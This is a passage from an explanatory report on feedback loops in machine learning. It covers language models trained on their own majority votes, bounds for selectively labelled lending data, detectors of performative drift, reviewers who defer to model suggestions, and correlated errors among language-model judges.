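Wilson and colleagues give a formula for the size of the remaining error relative to the update from true answers. Suppose 30 per cent of votes are wrong, a single error is as large as a single correct push, and the correct pushes are about as closely aligned as they measured. The remaining error is then 48 per cent of the update from true answers with 16 problems in a batch, 22 per cent with 256, and 4 per cent with 10,000. But if the errors are as closely aligned with one another as the correct pushes are, the remaining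 error never falls below 30 per cent, however large the batch.

The researchers tested this by reversing some of the rewards in a set graded with true answers. In one version they chose which rewards to reverse at random, and in another they reversed the same share by a rule that penalised long correct responses and rewarded short wrong ones. The table shows how closely the resulting update matched the one from true answers. A value of 1 means the two had the same direction, and a negative value means the update pointed away from the one from true answers. Values slightly above 1 are due to sampling error.

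| Share of rewards reversed | At random | By the length rule |
|---|---|---|
| about 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| about 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| about 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

Majority votes had a similar effect to the random reversals. On all five models tested, the expected update from majority votes pointed in the same direction as the one from true answers, within the margin of error.

Training also helped on problems outside the training set. Before training, the majority answer was wrong on 66 of 134 difficult held-out problems. After 20 steps, it was correct on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as resampling alone would change. It became wrong on only about 3 of the other 68.

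Training on true answers still improved accuracy more than training on majority votes. On the full set of 500 test problems, voting raised the accuracy of a single answer by 23.7 percentage points, and true answers raised it by 26.2. The difference was larger for the accuracy of the most common answer, which rose from 74.7 to 77.2 per cent with voting and to 84.5 with true answers. So most of the gain from voting came from giving the existing majority answer more often. On the training problems, the gap between majority share and accuracy grew from 9 to 15 points with voting and stayed at 9 to 10 with true answers.

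### When errors don't cancel

An institutional error would behave like the length rule. If a model has learned to misjudge every application from a certain town, its wrong votes will push in the same direction, and a larger batch won't cancel them out. Wilson and colleagues expect errors not to cancel when a misconception is widely shared, or when training returns to the same problems until the errors on them build up. Even over nine steps of their experiment, errors accumulated slightly faster than unrelated errors would have.

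Ding describes how a small shared error could grow into a collapse. Suppose a model leans towards yes on half of its problems and towards no on the other half. Some parameters affect only one problem, but one shared parameter makes yes more likely on all of them. By chance, a few batches contain more votes for yes, so training moves the shared parameter slightly towards yes. Some problems with nearly tied votes then switch to yes, and their votes push the parameter further.

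Meanwhile, the model is becoming more certain of its answer to each problem, which makes that answer harder to change. With three votes per problem, the shared push grows only while the typical problem's preferred answer has a probability below about 79 per cent. The outcome therefore depends on whether the answers settle before the shared push is strong enough to change them. In one pass through 10,000 problems, the shared parameter gets 10,000 updates, while each problem's own parameters get one. Adding problems therefore gives the shared push more updates in which to grow before the answers settle.

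In Ding's simulations, 80 per cent of the problems began with a correct majority. At one strength of sharing and an initial certainty of about 62 per cent, collapse became more likely than not above roughly 536 problems. In the runs that collapsed, the self-assigned reward reached 0.999 while accuracy fell from 80 to 50 per cent, the level of chance. Ding reports that He and colleagues found a similar pattern in language models, whose training was stable with 128 problems or fewer but consistently went wrong with 512 or more.

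Ding also trained a small neural network to say which half of a six-digit number had the larger sum. The network never collapsed when it was designed so that no parameter could push all answers the same way, but adding a shared parameter brought the collapse back. This is good evidence for the mechanism, but the theory predicted collapse poorly. For one confident network, the theory implied that the shared push would not grow, yet 17 of 42 runs collapsed. Ding did not test a pretrained language model.

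### Rewarding rare answers

If training makes a model too certain, an obvious remedy is an exploration bonus, an extra reward for uncommon answers. Hwang and Hwang (November 2026) calculate how large this bonus must be. In their version, an answer given by N of G samples earns an extra c × log(G/N), where c sets the strength of the bonus.

If seven of eight samples agree, each common answer earns 1 for winning the vote plus a bonus of 0.13c, where c sets the size of the bonus. The rare answer earns only a bonus, of 2.08c. It earns more than a common answer if c is above 0.514, and training then moves the model away from complete agreement. For G samples of which all but one agree, the threshold is 1/log(G − 1).

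The threshold changes with a detail of the software. GRPO, a widely used training algorithm, divides the rewards for each problem by their standard deviation. With seven votes against one, this roughly triples the reward for winning. A bonus added before the division grows too, but one added afterwards does not, and so has to be larger:

| Samples per problem | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
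| Threshold if added before the division | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| Added after, to prevent collapse | 1.38 | 0.94 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Added after, to undo collapse | 1.55 | 1.53 | 1.67 | 1.95 |

The researchers tested the theory on two language models with 1.5 billion parameters. One answered multiple-choice questions with a single letter. The other, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, trained for 200 steps on 128 mathematics problems, with eight samples each. The researchers counted a problem as collapsed if at least 95 per cent of its samples gave the same answer. Without a bonus, 66 to 79 per cent of eligible problems collapsed. A bonus of 0.6 added before the division reduced this to 2 per cent or less, but the same bonus added afterwards made little difference. The measured thresholds were between 0.45 and 0.6 before the division and between 1.2 and 1.8 after it, as predicted.

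Preventing collapse did not make the model more accurate. The accuracy of a single answer was 35.4 per cent before training, 48.1 per cent after training without the bonus, and 36.5 per cent after training with it. But the bonus helped the model keep producing correct answers even when they were in the minority. The model got at least one of 32 answers right on 71.0 per cent of problems with the bonus and 56.1 per cent without it.

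A separate model that scores solutions could recover only some of these. When it chose the best of 32 answers, accuracy was 60.3 per cent for the original, untrained model, 52.6 per cent after training without the bonus and 56.9 per cent after training with it. Hwang and Hwang prove that when a model is trained on a single problem, a bonus that treats all answers alike can't change which answer is most common. Correcting a wrong majority requires some other information about which answer is right.

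### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement is about the word "collapse". Hwang and Hwang use it for a model that gives the same answer each time it attempts a given problem, which can happen while accuracy rises. In Shafayat and colleagues' experiment and Rahman and colleagues' example, the model gave the same answer to nearly all problems, which destroys accuracy.

The studies also trained on different numbers of problems for different lengths of time:

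| Study | Model | Problems in training set | Length of training | Result of voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 30, maths | accuracy level from about step 125 | gains, then a plateau |
| Hwang and Hwang | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 128, maths | 200 steps of 16 problems | gains, one answer per problem |
| Rahman and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B | 1,024, science | collapse after about 500 steps of 64 problems | brief gains, then the same answer everywhere |
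| Shafayat and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 17,398, maths | peak at 400–600 steps of 16 problems | large gains, then the same answer everywhere |
| Wilson and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Base | about 29,000, maths | 20 steps of 256 problems | gains, some wrong majorities corrected |

When the set of problems is small, training returns to each problem many times and tends to lock in the answer that was initially in the majority. Hwang and Hwang chose problems so that half of these initial majorities were wrong. Accuracy without a bonus ended at 48.1 per cent, close to the 50 per cent limit that the single-problem argument implies. Once all the samples for a problem agree, the usual algorithms stop learning from it. These runs are therefore stable in the same sense as a performatively stable model, and they keep the wrong answers along with the right ones.

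When a model trains on many different problems, what it learns from one can help with another, and unrelated errors cancel. This fits Wilson and colleagues' results and the early gains on DAPO. If training continues, a shared push towards one answer can become dominant, as in Ding's theory. Parameter sharing would then explain both the early corrections and the later collapse.

Wilson and colleagues probably stopped too early to see a collapse. Their 20 steps covered 5,120 problems, while accuracy on DAPO peaked after 6,400 to 9,600. The share of responses with a readable final answer had already fallen from 84 per cent at step 8 to 75 per cent at step 20, which was a sign of trouble. Accuracy on DAPO began to decline before the model had gone through the training set once, so collapse doesn't require repeated problems.

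The results also depend on the starting model. Rahman and colleagues found that majority voting helped only models specialised in mathematics, and He and colleagues conclude that the timing of collapse depends more on the starting model than on engineering choices. No study has varied the model, the number of problems and the length of training together, so this explanation fits the results but has not been tested as a whole.

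### What the safeguards can detect

Most of the proposed safeguards monitor or change how much a model agrees with itself:

| Safeguard | Information it uses | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Stop when held-out accuracy peaks | true answers to a small set of problems | errors on kinds of problem not in the set |
| Take votes from the original model | that model's answers | the original model's mistakes |
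| Train only on problems with a large majority | majority share | confident mistakes |
| Give less weight to problems with few distinct answers | number of distinct answers | whether any answer is right |
| Reward rare answers | how common each answer is | whether the common answer is right |
| Reward a balanced mix of answers across problems | overall share of each answer | whether each problem gets the right one |

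Shafayat and colleagues tested the first three. Accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on every test set, so true answers to 1 per cent of DAPO, about 174 problems, were enough to decide when to stop training. Votes from the original model kept training stable and produced about the same accuracy as fresh votes. Wilson and colleagues found that such votes were nearly as accurate as fresh ones but produced far less of the update that true answers would produce, so they may prevent collapse but also reduce learning. Shafayat and colleagues also found that training on only the one-third of problems with the largest majorities delayed the collapse, and the model did about as well as one trained on true answers to the whole set.

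Yang and colleagues penalised low diversity and weighted votes by the model's confidence, which raised accuracy on the AIME problems only from 22.1 to 23.5 per cent. Ding's reward for a balanced mix of answers stopped the small network from giving the same answer every time. Accuracy still fell to chance, because the network switched to another pattern that produced equal numbers of each answer but had nothing to do with the task. A monitor that checked only for repeated answers would have missed this failure.

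Better preparation before the voting can also help. Rahman and colleagues trained a Llama model on 52 billion tokens (short pieces of text) of mathematical material, then on 43,500 problems with worked solutions that reached the right answer. These solutions brought in outside evidence before the voting began, and majority voting then improved a model family that it had previously made worse.

He and colleagues favour rewards based on checking an answer, which is often easier than finding one. In their preliminary experiments, a model that verified its own solutions kept improving without the collapse they saw under voting.

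## What the loop's own records can show

Few organisations have a set of independently checked answers, but most have years of past decisions, earlier versions of the model, and outcomes for the cases they approved. Analysts can use these records to estimate how strongly a model shapes its own data. It is harder, and sometimes impossible, to tell from the records whether the model is right.

### Two worlds with identical files

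Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications, approves 700 and rejects 300. Of the 700 approved applicants, 665 (95 per cent) repay. The lender's files would be the same whether all or none of the 300 rejected applicants would have repaid, because nobody lent to them and so there was no repayment or default to record.

The files are identical in world A and world B, so any test that an analyst runs on them gives the same result in both. In world A, 66.5 per cent of all applicants would repay, and the lender's decisions were right in 96.5 per cent of cases. Its only mistakes were the 35 loans that defaulted. In world B, 96.5 per cent of applicants would repay, and the lender's decisions were right in only 66.5 per cent of cases.

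The range is as wide as the share of applicants without a recorded outcome, here 30 percentage points, so more applications in the same proportions would not narrow it. For a group that the lender always rejects, the range runs from 0 to 100 per cent. The same range applies to all applicants at St George's, because the recorded label was the decision itself and no applicant had a recorded outcome.

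### Assumptions that narrow the range

An analyst can narrow the range by assuming something about the missing outcomes. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, start from worst-case bounds of this kind, which the economist Charles Manski developed, and work out what various assumptions add. The table applies their approach to the invented lender:

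| Assumption or extra information | Share of all applicants who would repay |
|---|---|
| None | 66.5–96.5% |
| Rejected applicants would default at least as often as approved ones | 66.5–95% |
| They would default one to three times as often | 92–95% |
| 20% of them defaulted on a credit card, and card and loan outcomes match in 90% of cases | 87.5–93.5% |
| A second loan officer, given similar applicants at random, approved 900 of 1,000, and 60 defaulted | 84–94% |

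The second and third rows depend on the analyst's judgement, which can't be confirmed from the files. The credit card row uses other companies' records and assumes that card defaults are as informative about rejected applicants as about approved ones.

The last row works because random assignment gives both officers the same mix of applicants, apart from chance differences. The second officer's files show that at least 840 in 1,000 applicants would repay and at least 60 would default. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses bounds of this type, which Balke and Pearl derived in 1994, and notes that they are the tightest possible. The bounds can also show that an assumption is false. If rejected applicants were as reliable as approved ones, 95 per cent of all applicants would repay, but the second officer's 60 defaults mean that at most 94 per cent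 would. If both officers always reject the same group, however, the range for that group is still 0 to 100 per cent.

Rambachan and colleagues applied their method to 372,346 loan applications at Commonwealth Bank of Australia, about a third of which became loans. The rest included applicants who turned down the bank's offer. If funded and unfunded applicants with the same recorded features would default equally often, the credit score they tested had an AUC of 0.637, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. If unfunded applicants might default up to 1.5 times as often, the AUC could be anywhere from 0.575 to 0.705, which is a wide range for a fairly mild assumption.

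The method can also show how wrong an assumption must be to change a conclusion. The score's average squared error was 24 per cent larger for applicants with below-median incomes. That gap could disappear only if unfunded applicants were at least 1.69 times as likely to default as similar funded ones. Someone who knows the market can judge whether a ratio that high is plausible.

### Estimating feedback from three models

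Because the error rate can't be determined from the files, several methods test only whether the model influences its own data, which is easier to determine. Influence and error can occur separately. The program at St George's discriminated from the start, when all its labels still came from human assessors. A recommender system can strongly influence what its users watch and still become more accurate if their responses are informative.

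In Hardt's model of retraining, part of each label comes from the deployed model and the rest from a stable signal that the model doesn't affect. Engineers can estimate the strength of the feedback from three successive versions. Suppose the predictions for a case are 2.00, 2.40 and 2.76 on a ten-point scale. The changes are 0.40 and 0.36, so without regularisation the feedback strength is

β = 0.36/0.40 = 0.9.

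With a regularisation penalty of δ, the engineers multiply this ratio by 1 + δ. The same changes with a penalty of 0.5 would mean a feedback strength of 1.35, enough to make an unpenalised model run away. For many cases, they multiply each case's two changes together, average the products, and divide by the average squared first change.

The part of the label that doesn't come from the model is then 2.40 − 0.9 × 2.00 = 0.60, and the stable prediction is 0.60/(1 − 0.9) = 6.0. The engineers can move straight to 6.0 after two rounds of retraining instead of waiting for dozens more. If feedback is stronger for some types of case than others, they can do the calculation separately for each type. This would correct the ranking of two equally good videos whose audiences follow recommendations to different degrees.

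But suppose the applicant deserved 6.5, and assessors took off half a point because she was a woman. The calculation would still give 6.0. It removes only the model's influence on the label, so the assessors' prejudice remains. The result could even make an institutional error look more credible, because the engineers could truthfully report that the score was free of feedback.

The method also stops working once the model settles. Both changes are then zero, so their ratio is undefined and can't show whether feedback is strong, weak or absent. Hardt's result also assumes unlimited data. With limited data, the changes may be too small to distinguish from noise even before the model settles.

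Outside changes can be just as misleading. If a more lenient assessor joined after the first retraining and raised the independent part of the label from 0.60 to 0.70, the second change would be 0.46 instead of 0.36. The ratio would be 1.15, which suggests runaway feedback, although the true feedback strength is still 0.9. If the independent part fell to 0.24, the second change would be zero and the loop would seem to have no feedback.

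### Why ordinary logs can suggest influence where there is none

Wager, Chamandy and colleagues (2013) point out in *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors* that today's predictions almost always correlate with tomorrow's, with or without feedback. Checking for that correlation is a simpler test, but it can't show whether feedback is present. A web page that was popular on Monday will probably be popular on Tuesday, whatever a search engine predicted about it.

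One way to detect a feedback loop is to add a small random number to each prediction before the system uses it. If later predictions rise and fall with these random numbers, the model must be influencing its own inputs, because nothing else connects the two. A pilot study tested this method on a predictor in a live search engine.

But measuring feedback with small disturbances takes many cases. In the simplest version, the standard error of the estimated feedback is the usual spread of the next predictions, divided by the spread of the added noise and by the square root of the number of cases. If predictions normally vary by 10 points and the noise by 1 point, 10,000 cases give a standard error of 0.1. That is enough to detect a feedback strength of 0.9, but to detect a strength of 0.1 the engineers would want closer to a million cases.

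Comparing outcomes between people who received different predictions has a similar problem. Suppose 20 per cent of borrowers labelled risky default, compared with 5 per cent of those labelled safe. The label may have caused some defaults by raising interest rates, or the model may just be good at identifying risky borrowers. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, explain that this comparison will often find influence where there is none, because a classifier is meant to put different kinds of people into different groups. They propose assigning predictions at random for a while and then comparing outcomes.

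They also give a formula for the number of cases needed to detect such an effect. Each group needs about 31 people if a prediction raises the default rate from 10 to 30 per cent, about 1,900 if it raises the rate from 10 to 12 per cent, and about 7,200 if the rise is only to 11 per cent. These are minimums, because the formula gives the sample size at which an average result only just reaches significance. At that size the test would still miss the effect about half the time, and a reliable test would need roughly twice as many people.

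Gower-Winter and Krempl tried the test on data from ZOZOTOWN, an online fashion shop that had placed some recommended items at random on the left, centre or right of the page. They treated the position as the prediction and a click as the outcome. In the full dataset for men's clothing, position had a small but significant effect. The test detected this effect in only 52 per cent of random samples of 100,000. An organisation that finds no influence may therefore have too little data to detect it.

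### A detector for changing data

Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, developed a test for performative drift, meaning a change in incoming cases that the model's own predictions cause. For example, if a lender approves a certain kind of applicant, more people like them may apply. The test has three stages:

1. A fixed pattern replaces the model's predictions for some or all incoming cases. The pattern divides the range of one feature, such as income, into bands, and alternates between predicting yes and no from one band to the next. After a set number of cases, such as 1,000, the yes and no bands swap.
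2. For each of these periods, the detector compares the first 100 cases with the last 100. It calculates how the share of correctly predicted cases changed, and how the share of wrongly predicted ones did.
3. A statistical test compares these two sets of changes across all the periods. A significant difference counts as performative drift.

Swapping the bands helps separate the model's influence from other causes. A recession may bring in riskier applicants, but it would do so regardless of which income band is currently being approved. Swapping works less well if outside changes happen more often than the swaps, or if a cluster of cases moves from one band to another during a period.

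The method assumes that people respond within a single period, and that the new cases resemble the old ones closely enough to fall in the same band. It also needs the true label of every case it uses, whatever the prediction was. A lender doesn't have this label for the people it turns away.

The researchers knew of no real dataset with confirmed performative drift, so they simulated it, usually with 100,000 cases and 50 runs per setting. In one experiment, a yes made similar cases less common. The detector found the two strongest levels of drift in 94 to 100 per cent of runs, a weaker level in 50 per cent and the weakest in 4 per cent. It raised a false alarm in 10 per cent of runs without drift. Across all the experiments, the false alarm rate ranged from 0 to 20 per cent, which the researchers call low, although they had set the significance threshold at 1 per cent.

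The detector also worked poorly alongside an ordinary model that caused drift of its own:

| Share of cases the ordinary model handled | Runs in which the detector found the drift |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 25% | 58% |
| 50% | 4% |

The ordinary model quickly pushed the data into a stable state, which left no more drift to detect. Narrower bands raised the middle figure to 100 per cent but the last only to 12 per cent. An organisation would therefore have to start the test before its model had settled, and use an arbitrary pattern for most of the predictions. Gower-Winter and colleagues suggest using only the pattern at first, then gradually using the model for more cases. They acknowledge that deliberately misclassifying cases may be infeasible or unethical.

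They also added simulated drift to three real datasets. The detector worked almost perfectly on the loan application and water quality data, except at the weakest level of drift. It failed at every level on credit card transactions, of which only 0.17 per cent belonged to the rarer class. This gap is important because serious but uncommon outcomes are often what an organisation most wants to predict.

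A positive result would show that predictions affect which cases arrive, but not whether the decisions are right. Assessors can make the same mistake every year without affecting who applies, so a negative result would not rule out an institutional error.

### How much of a prediction comes from a person's background

In *Is Your Model Predicting the Past?*, Hardt and Kim (2022) use tests they call **backward baselines** to assess how much of a model's performance comes from facts that predate the person, such as place of birth or parents' education.

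One version predicts the outcome from background facts alone. If it predicts about as well as the full model, the model's other information adds little. In the extreme case, shuffling the scores at random among people with the same background would not make the predictions less accurate, so the scores would be no use for deciding which of them should get help.

The other version predicts the model's output instead of the outcome, so it works even when nobody has observed outcomes. Suppose a model approves 90 of 100 applicants from one town and 10 of 100 from another. Guessing yes for the first town and no for the second reproduces 180 of its 200 decisions. An auditor should compare that figure with the score of the best guess that ignores town, which here reproduces only 100. Otherwise, if a model approved 95 per cent of applicants in every town, its decisions would look 95 per cent predictable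 from town.

Hardt and Kim applied the tests to two large American surveys that interviewed the same people repeatedly. In a 2019 survey of 28,512 people, the models predicted who would have more than three medical visits or days of care over the year. Models that used only demographic facts did nearly as well as models that used all the earlier answers. In the other survey, the models predicted whose household income would exceed three times the poverty line. Background facts again accounted for much of the models' performance.

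Hardt and Kim also tested COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts have used to estimate the risk of reoffending. The number of prior convictions alone appeared to account for all of the score's predictive power. But convictions happen during a person's life, and they depend partly on what the person did and partly on where the police were looking. Education and marital status, which Hardt and Kim counted as background in the income survey, also depend partly on the person's choices. They acknowledge that deciding what counts as background is not a purely technical question.

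These tests do not measure influence or error. Age affects how much medical care people need, so a model that relies on it may be accurate. A model that penalizes applicants for their names may also do well on the test if the penalty is small and exam grades account for most of the variation in its scores.

The tests could still have been useful at St George's. An auditor with only the program's gradings and each applicant's sex, surname and birthplace could have measured how well those three facts predicted the gradings. Years before Collier found the pattern, this would have revealed it as something to investigate, but it would not have shown whether the pattern was justified.

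### Warning signs and their innocent explanations

Organisations can also look for trouble with simple counts from their existing records.

**Rising agreement.** If the agreement rate between the model and the staff who review its decisions rises from 85 to 97 per cent over several versions, the staff may have started copying the model. Standard monitoring tends to miss this because it checks for rising error. DDM, a popular drift detector, raises an alarm only when a model's measured error goes up. It missed the performative drift in every scenario Gower-Winter and colleagues tried, because the feedback lowered the measured error.

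The agreement rate may have risen because the model improved, staff made fewer random slips, or the cases became easier. An analyst can check whether the cases became easier by comparing the agreement rate on similar cases from different years, but this won't distinguish copying from real improvement. Language models trained on their own majority votes present the same problem, because the share of votes for the majority answer rises whether that answer is right or wrong.

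**Shrinking variety of outputs.** A model that once divided complaints evenly among four categories may now put 85 per cent in one and 5 per cent in each of the others. A common measure of variety, the exponential of the entropy, gives the number of equally used categories that would be just as varied. In this example, it falls from 4 to about 1.8. The drop may mean the model is learning from its own most likely answers and losing the rarer categories.

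But the outputs may have narrowed because the complaints changed, for instance if a billing fault led thousands of customers to write about the same thing. Or the model may have stopped giving different answers to identical complaints. It helps to measure the variety of the incoming text as well. If the complaints are as varied as before but the outputs have narrowed, there is more reason to read a sample of the complaints. Steady variety in the outputs doesn't prove that the model is working well, since Ding's small network produced a balanced mix of useless answers.

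**Groups that never receive a positive decision.** An organisation can list every group in its records with the number of applications and the date of the last approval. A long run of rejections in one group may be preventing the organisation from collecting the evidence that would correct the model.

A group may also have no approvals for a good reason, such as a legal minimum age, or just because it is small. If 20 per cent of its members would normally get approval, a group of 10 has an 11 per cent chance of getting none. An analyst who checks 200 such groups should expect about 21 with no approvals by chance. For a group of 50, the chance is about 1 in 70,000, so luck is not a reasonable explanation.

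The list should cover several years, because people who expect a rejection may stop applying and be missing from the latest records. A lender can use the count to identify the applicants whose outcomes it has never seen, but not to tell whether the rejections were right.

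## Second opinions from people and other models

An organisation can ask other people or models to judge cases it has already decided. With three judges, it can estimate how accurate each one is without knowing any true answers. This works only if the judges make their mistakes independently. Reviewers who can see a model's answer often make the same mistakes as the model, and language models often make the same mistakes as each other, even when they come from different companies.

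### Estimating accuracy from agreement

Suppose three judges answer yes or no on the same cases. Two of them agree when both are right or both are wrong. Assume that their mistakes are independent, and that each judge is wrong equally often whether the true answer is yes or no. If two judges have accuracies a and b, then

agreement = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b),

which is the same as

2 × agreement − 1 = (2a − 1)(2b − 1).

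Suppose the first and second judges agree on 74 per cent of cases, the first and third on 66 per cent, and the second and third on 62 per cent. Doubling each rate, as a proportion, and subtracting 1 gives 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives 0.64, which is the square of 2a − 1, where a is the first judge's accuracy. So 2a − 1 is 0.8, and the first judge is 90 per cent accurate. The same method gives 80 per cent for the second judge and 70 per cent for the third.

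The square root could also be −0.8, which would make the three judges 10, 20 and 30 per cent accurate. Judges that bad would agree with one another just as often, so the analyst has to assume that the three judges do better than guessing.

In 1979 Dawid and Skene published a more general method for estimating how often each judge mistakes one category for another. In 1980 Hui and Walter showed how to estimate the error rates of two diagnostic tests by giving both to two populations with different rates of disease. *Online Performance Estimation with Unlabeled Data* (2024) applies their approach to machine-learning classifiers. Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger prove in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (2014) that estimates of this kind approach the true accuracies as the number of cases grows, provided the errors are independent.

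The simple formula also depends on the condition about equal errors. Suppose half of all applicants deserve approval, and three judges each approve all of those and 40 per cent of the others. Each judge is 80 per cent accurate, but any two agree on 76 per cent of cases, so the formula estimates their accuracy at 86 per cent. *Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* (2023) criticises an earlier use of agreement rates for this reason. The more general methods avoid the problem by estimating a separate error rate for each class.

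### When the judges are not independent

Now suppose the second judge copies the first half the time. Their agreement rises from 74 to 87 per cent, and the second judge's agreement with the third rises from 62 to 64 per cent. The formula then gives these results:

| Judge | True accuracy | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| First | 90% | 96% |
| Second, who copies the first half the time | 85% | 90% |
| Third | 70% | 67% |

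The copying makes the first two judges look more accurate than they are and the third look less accurate. If the second judge copied every answer from the first, the formula would give both an estimated accuracy of 100 per cent, however bad the first one was.

A fourth judge could reveal this kind of copying, because four judges form six pairs and no set of four accuracies would explain all six agreement rates. But extra judges don't help if they all share an error. Suppose the judges all try to follow an office rule that gives the wrong answer in 20 per cent of cases, and random slips mean they follow it only 90, 80 and 70 per cent of the time. They agree with one another exactly as often as in the original example, so the formula again gives 90, 80 and 70 per cent. Those figures show how often the judges follow the rule, while their true accuracies are 74, 68 and 62 per cent. Adding a fourth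 judge from the same office wouldn't expose the error, because the six agreement rates would still be consistent with one another.

### Reviewers who see the model's answer first

Many organisations have a person check a model's suggestion and then treat the checked answer as the truth. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested what this does to the labels. They hired 410 people online to label 400 quotes from community conversations, half about health and vaccination in New York and half about local issues in Boston. Five people labelled each quote, and a label counted if at least three chose it. Some participants saw labels suggested by GPT-4, and others saw no suggestions.

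On the New York quotes, GPT-4's output had an average F1 score of 0.47 against the labels of people who had worked without help, and the same output scored 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions. A majority of annotators chose 40 per cent of GPT-4's labels when they worked without suggestions and 81 to 87 per cent when they saw them. Telling annotators that the suggestions came from AI did not remove the effect.

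GPT-4's suggestions also changed what the data seemed to show about the community. Unassisted annotators found four quotes in which people based their vaccine decisions on data, while annotators who saw the suggestions found 19. The task was subjective, so the experiment doesn't establish which labels were better, but it shows that an organisation could raise its model's score by about two-thirds just by letting the people who grade the model see its suggestions.

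People seem to be worst at catching the kind of mistake an institution is likely to repeat. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check emissions figures against tables from company reports. The figures were labelled as AI output, but the researchers had prepared them and planted errors. Reviewers caught 82 per cent of spelling errors, such as confused digits, and about 77 per cent of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31 per cent of the errors that required them to understand the rules for what counted as a correct figure.

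Every reviewer saw suggestions, so part of that gap may come from the difficulty of the rules rather than from deference. But reviewers who were favourable towards AI missed more errors than sceptics did. Sceptics were more accurate overall, even though they also rejected more correct figures. A bonus for the most accurate reviewers had no clear effect, and neither did starting with three wrong suggestions in a row. Reviewers rejected fewer figures if they had to supply the right one each time.

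Beck and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people who corrected a machine's suggestions made more systematic errors, while people working alone made more random ones. Systematic errors are worse for an organisation that will train a model on the results, because the model can average out random errors but learns systematic ones.

### When reviewed labels train the next model

The same thing can happen in hospitals. *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) points out that clinicians who change their decisions because of an imperfect model also change the outcomes in future data. *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022) warns that updates can amplify a model's errors unless somebody works to prevent it. A doctor who accepts a wrong diagnosis from the model puts it in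 the patient's file, and the next model learns it as a doctor's diagnosis.

Doctors' trust in a model can also delay the discovery that it has become less accurate. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) simulated doctors who treated nearly everyone above a predicted risk of 50 per cent and almost nobody below it. When the model had deteriorated mainly for high-risk patients, this trust greatly delayed detection, because the patients still useful for checking the model were mostly those whose risk had changed less. In another simulation, where the changes were spread differently, trust made little difference.

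Some organisations keep human and model-made labels separate but train on both. *Automating Data Annotation under Strategic Human Agents* (Xie and Zhang, 2024) studies a college that retrains its admissions model every year. Most of the new labels come from the previous model and a few from staff. Applicants learn what the model rewards and improve their applications accordingly.

In a small illustration, the training data start with two qualified and two unqualified applicants. Four new applicants adapt to the model. It labels all four as qualified, though only three are. Staff label two more people, one as qualified and one as unqualified. The share of positive labels has now risen from 50 to 70 per cent, so the next model is more likely to accept applicants. Xie and Zhang prove that the acceptance rate rises every round and reaches 100 per cent if human labels are scarce enough. In experiments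 on several datasets, with 100 human labels for every 2,000 from the model, the rate rose towards 100 per cent.

Having the model label applicants at random according to its estimated probabilities could stop the drift. Similarly, if two-thirds of the women in a dataset are nurses, a classifier that labels a random two-thirds of them as nurses preserves the true proportion. But random labelling did not remove bias in the human labels. If staff underrated one of two equally qualified groups, the gap in acceptance rates stayed the same indefinitely. Without random labelling, the gap closed only once the college accepted everyone.

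### Errors that language models share

Another language model is a much cheaper second judge than a person, and it needn't see the first model's answer. But models trained on similar data can make the same mistakes without copying each other. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent expected by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

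In the vaccination experiment, GPT-4 and Meta's Llama also agreed more with each other than either did with unassisted people. Llama had an F1 of 0.62 against GPT-4's labels, while both models scored below 0.5 against the human labels. An organisation that used one model to check the other would have overestimated how well the models matched human readers.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much a panel of models adds. Nine models from seven developers judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, on 1,000 items that 100 people had also labelled. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

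n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2.

At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent ones. All nine models gave the same answer on 319 items and were wrong on 9 per cent of them, compared with about 0.02 per cent if their errors had been independent. The Dawid–Skene method did slightly worse than a simple majority vote, 70.7 per cent against 72.0, because it also assumes independence. Ten human annotators were equivalent to four to six independent ones across three datasets, but this estimate may be too high because the majority opinion of the same pool of people was used as the correct answer.

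Newer models have the same problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses. Each was 91 to 93 per cent accurate, but their errors correlated at 0.56. Smaller open-weight models were about 66 per cent accurate, but their errors correlated at 0.07 with those of leading models.

The table uses these figures for a rough calculation of what a second judge would reveal about a first one that gets 80 of 1,000 cases wrong:

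| Second judge | First judge's errors exposed by disagreement | Disagreements to investigate |
|---|---|---|
| 92% accurate, independent | 74 | 147 |
| Another leading model | 32 | 65 |
| Smaller open-weight model | 44 | 348 |

The weaker model exposes more of the errors, but someone would have to investigate five times as many disagreements to find them. When two leading models agree, they are wrong in about 5 per cent of cases, a modest improvement on the 8 per cent for one model alone. In the experiment, a mixed panel of 11 models provided more independent evidence than the three leading ones. However, its majority vote was slightly less accurate on one dataset (91.5 against 93.3 per cent) and more accurate on the other.

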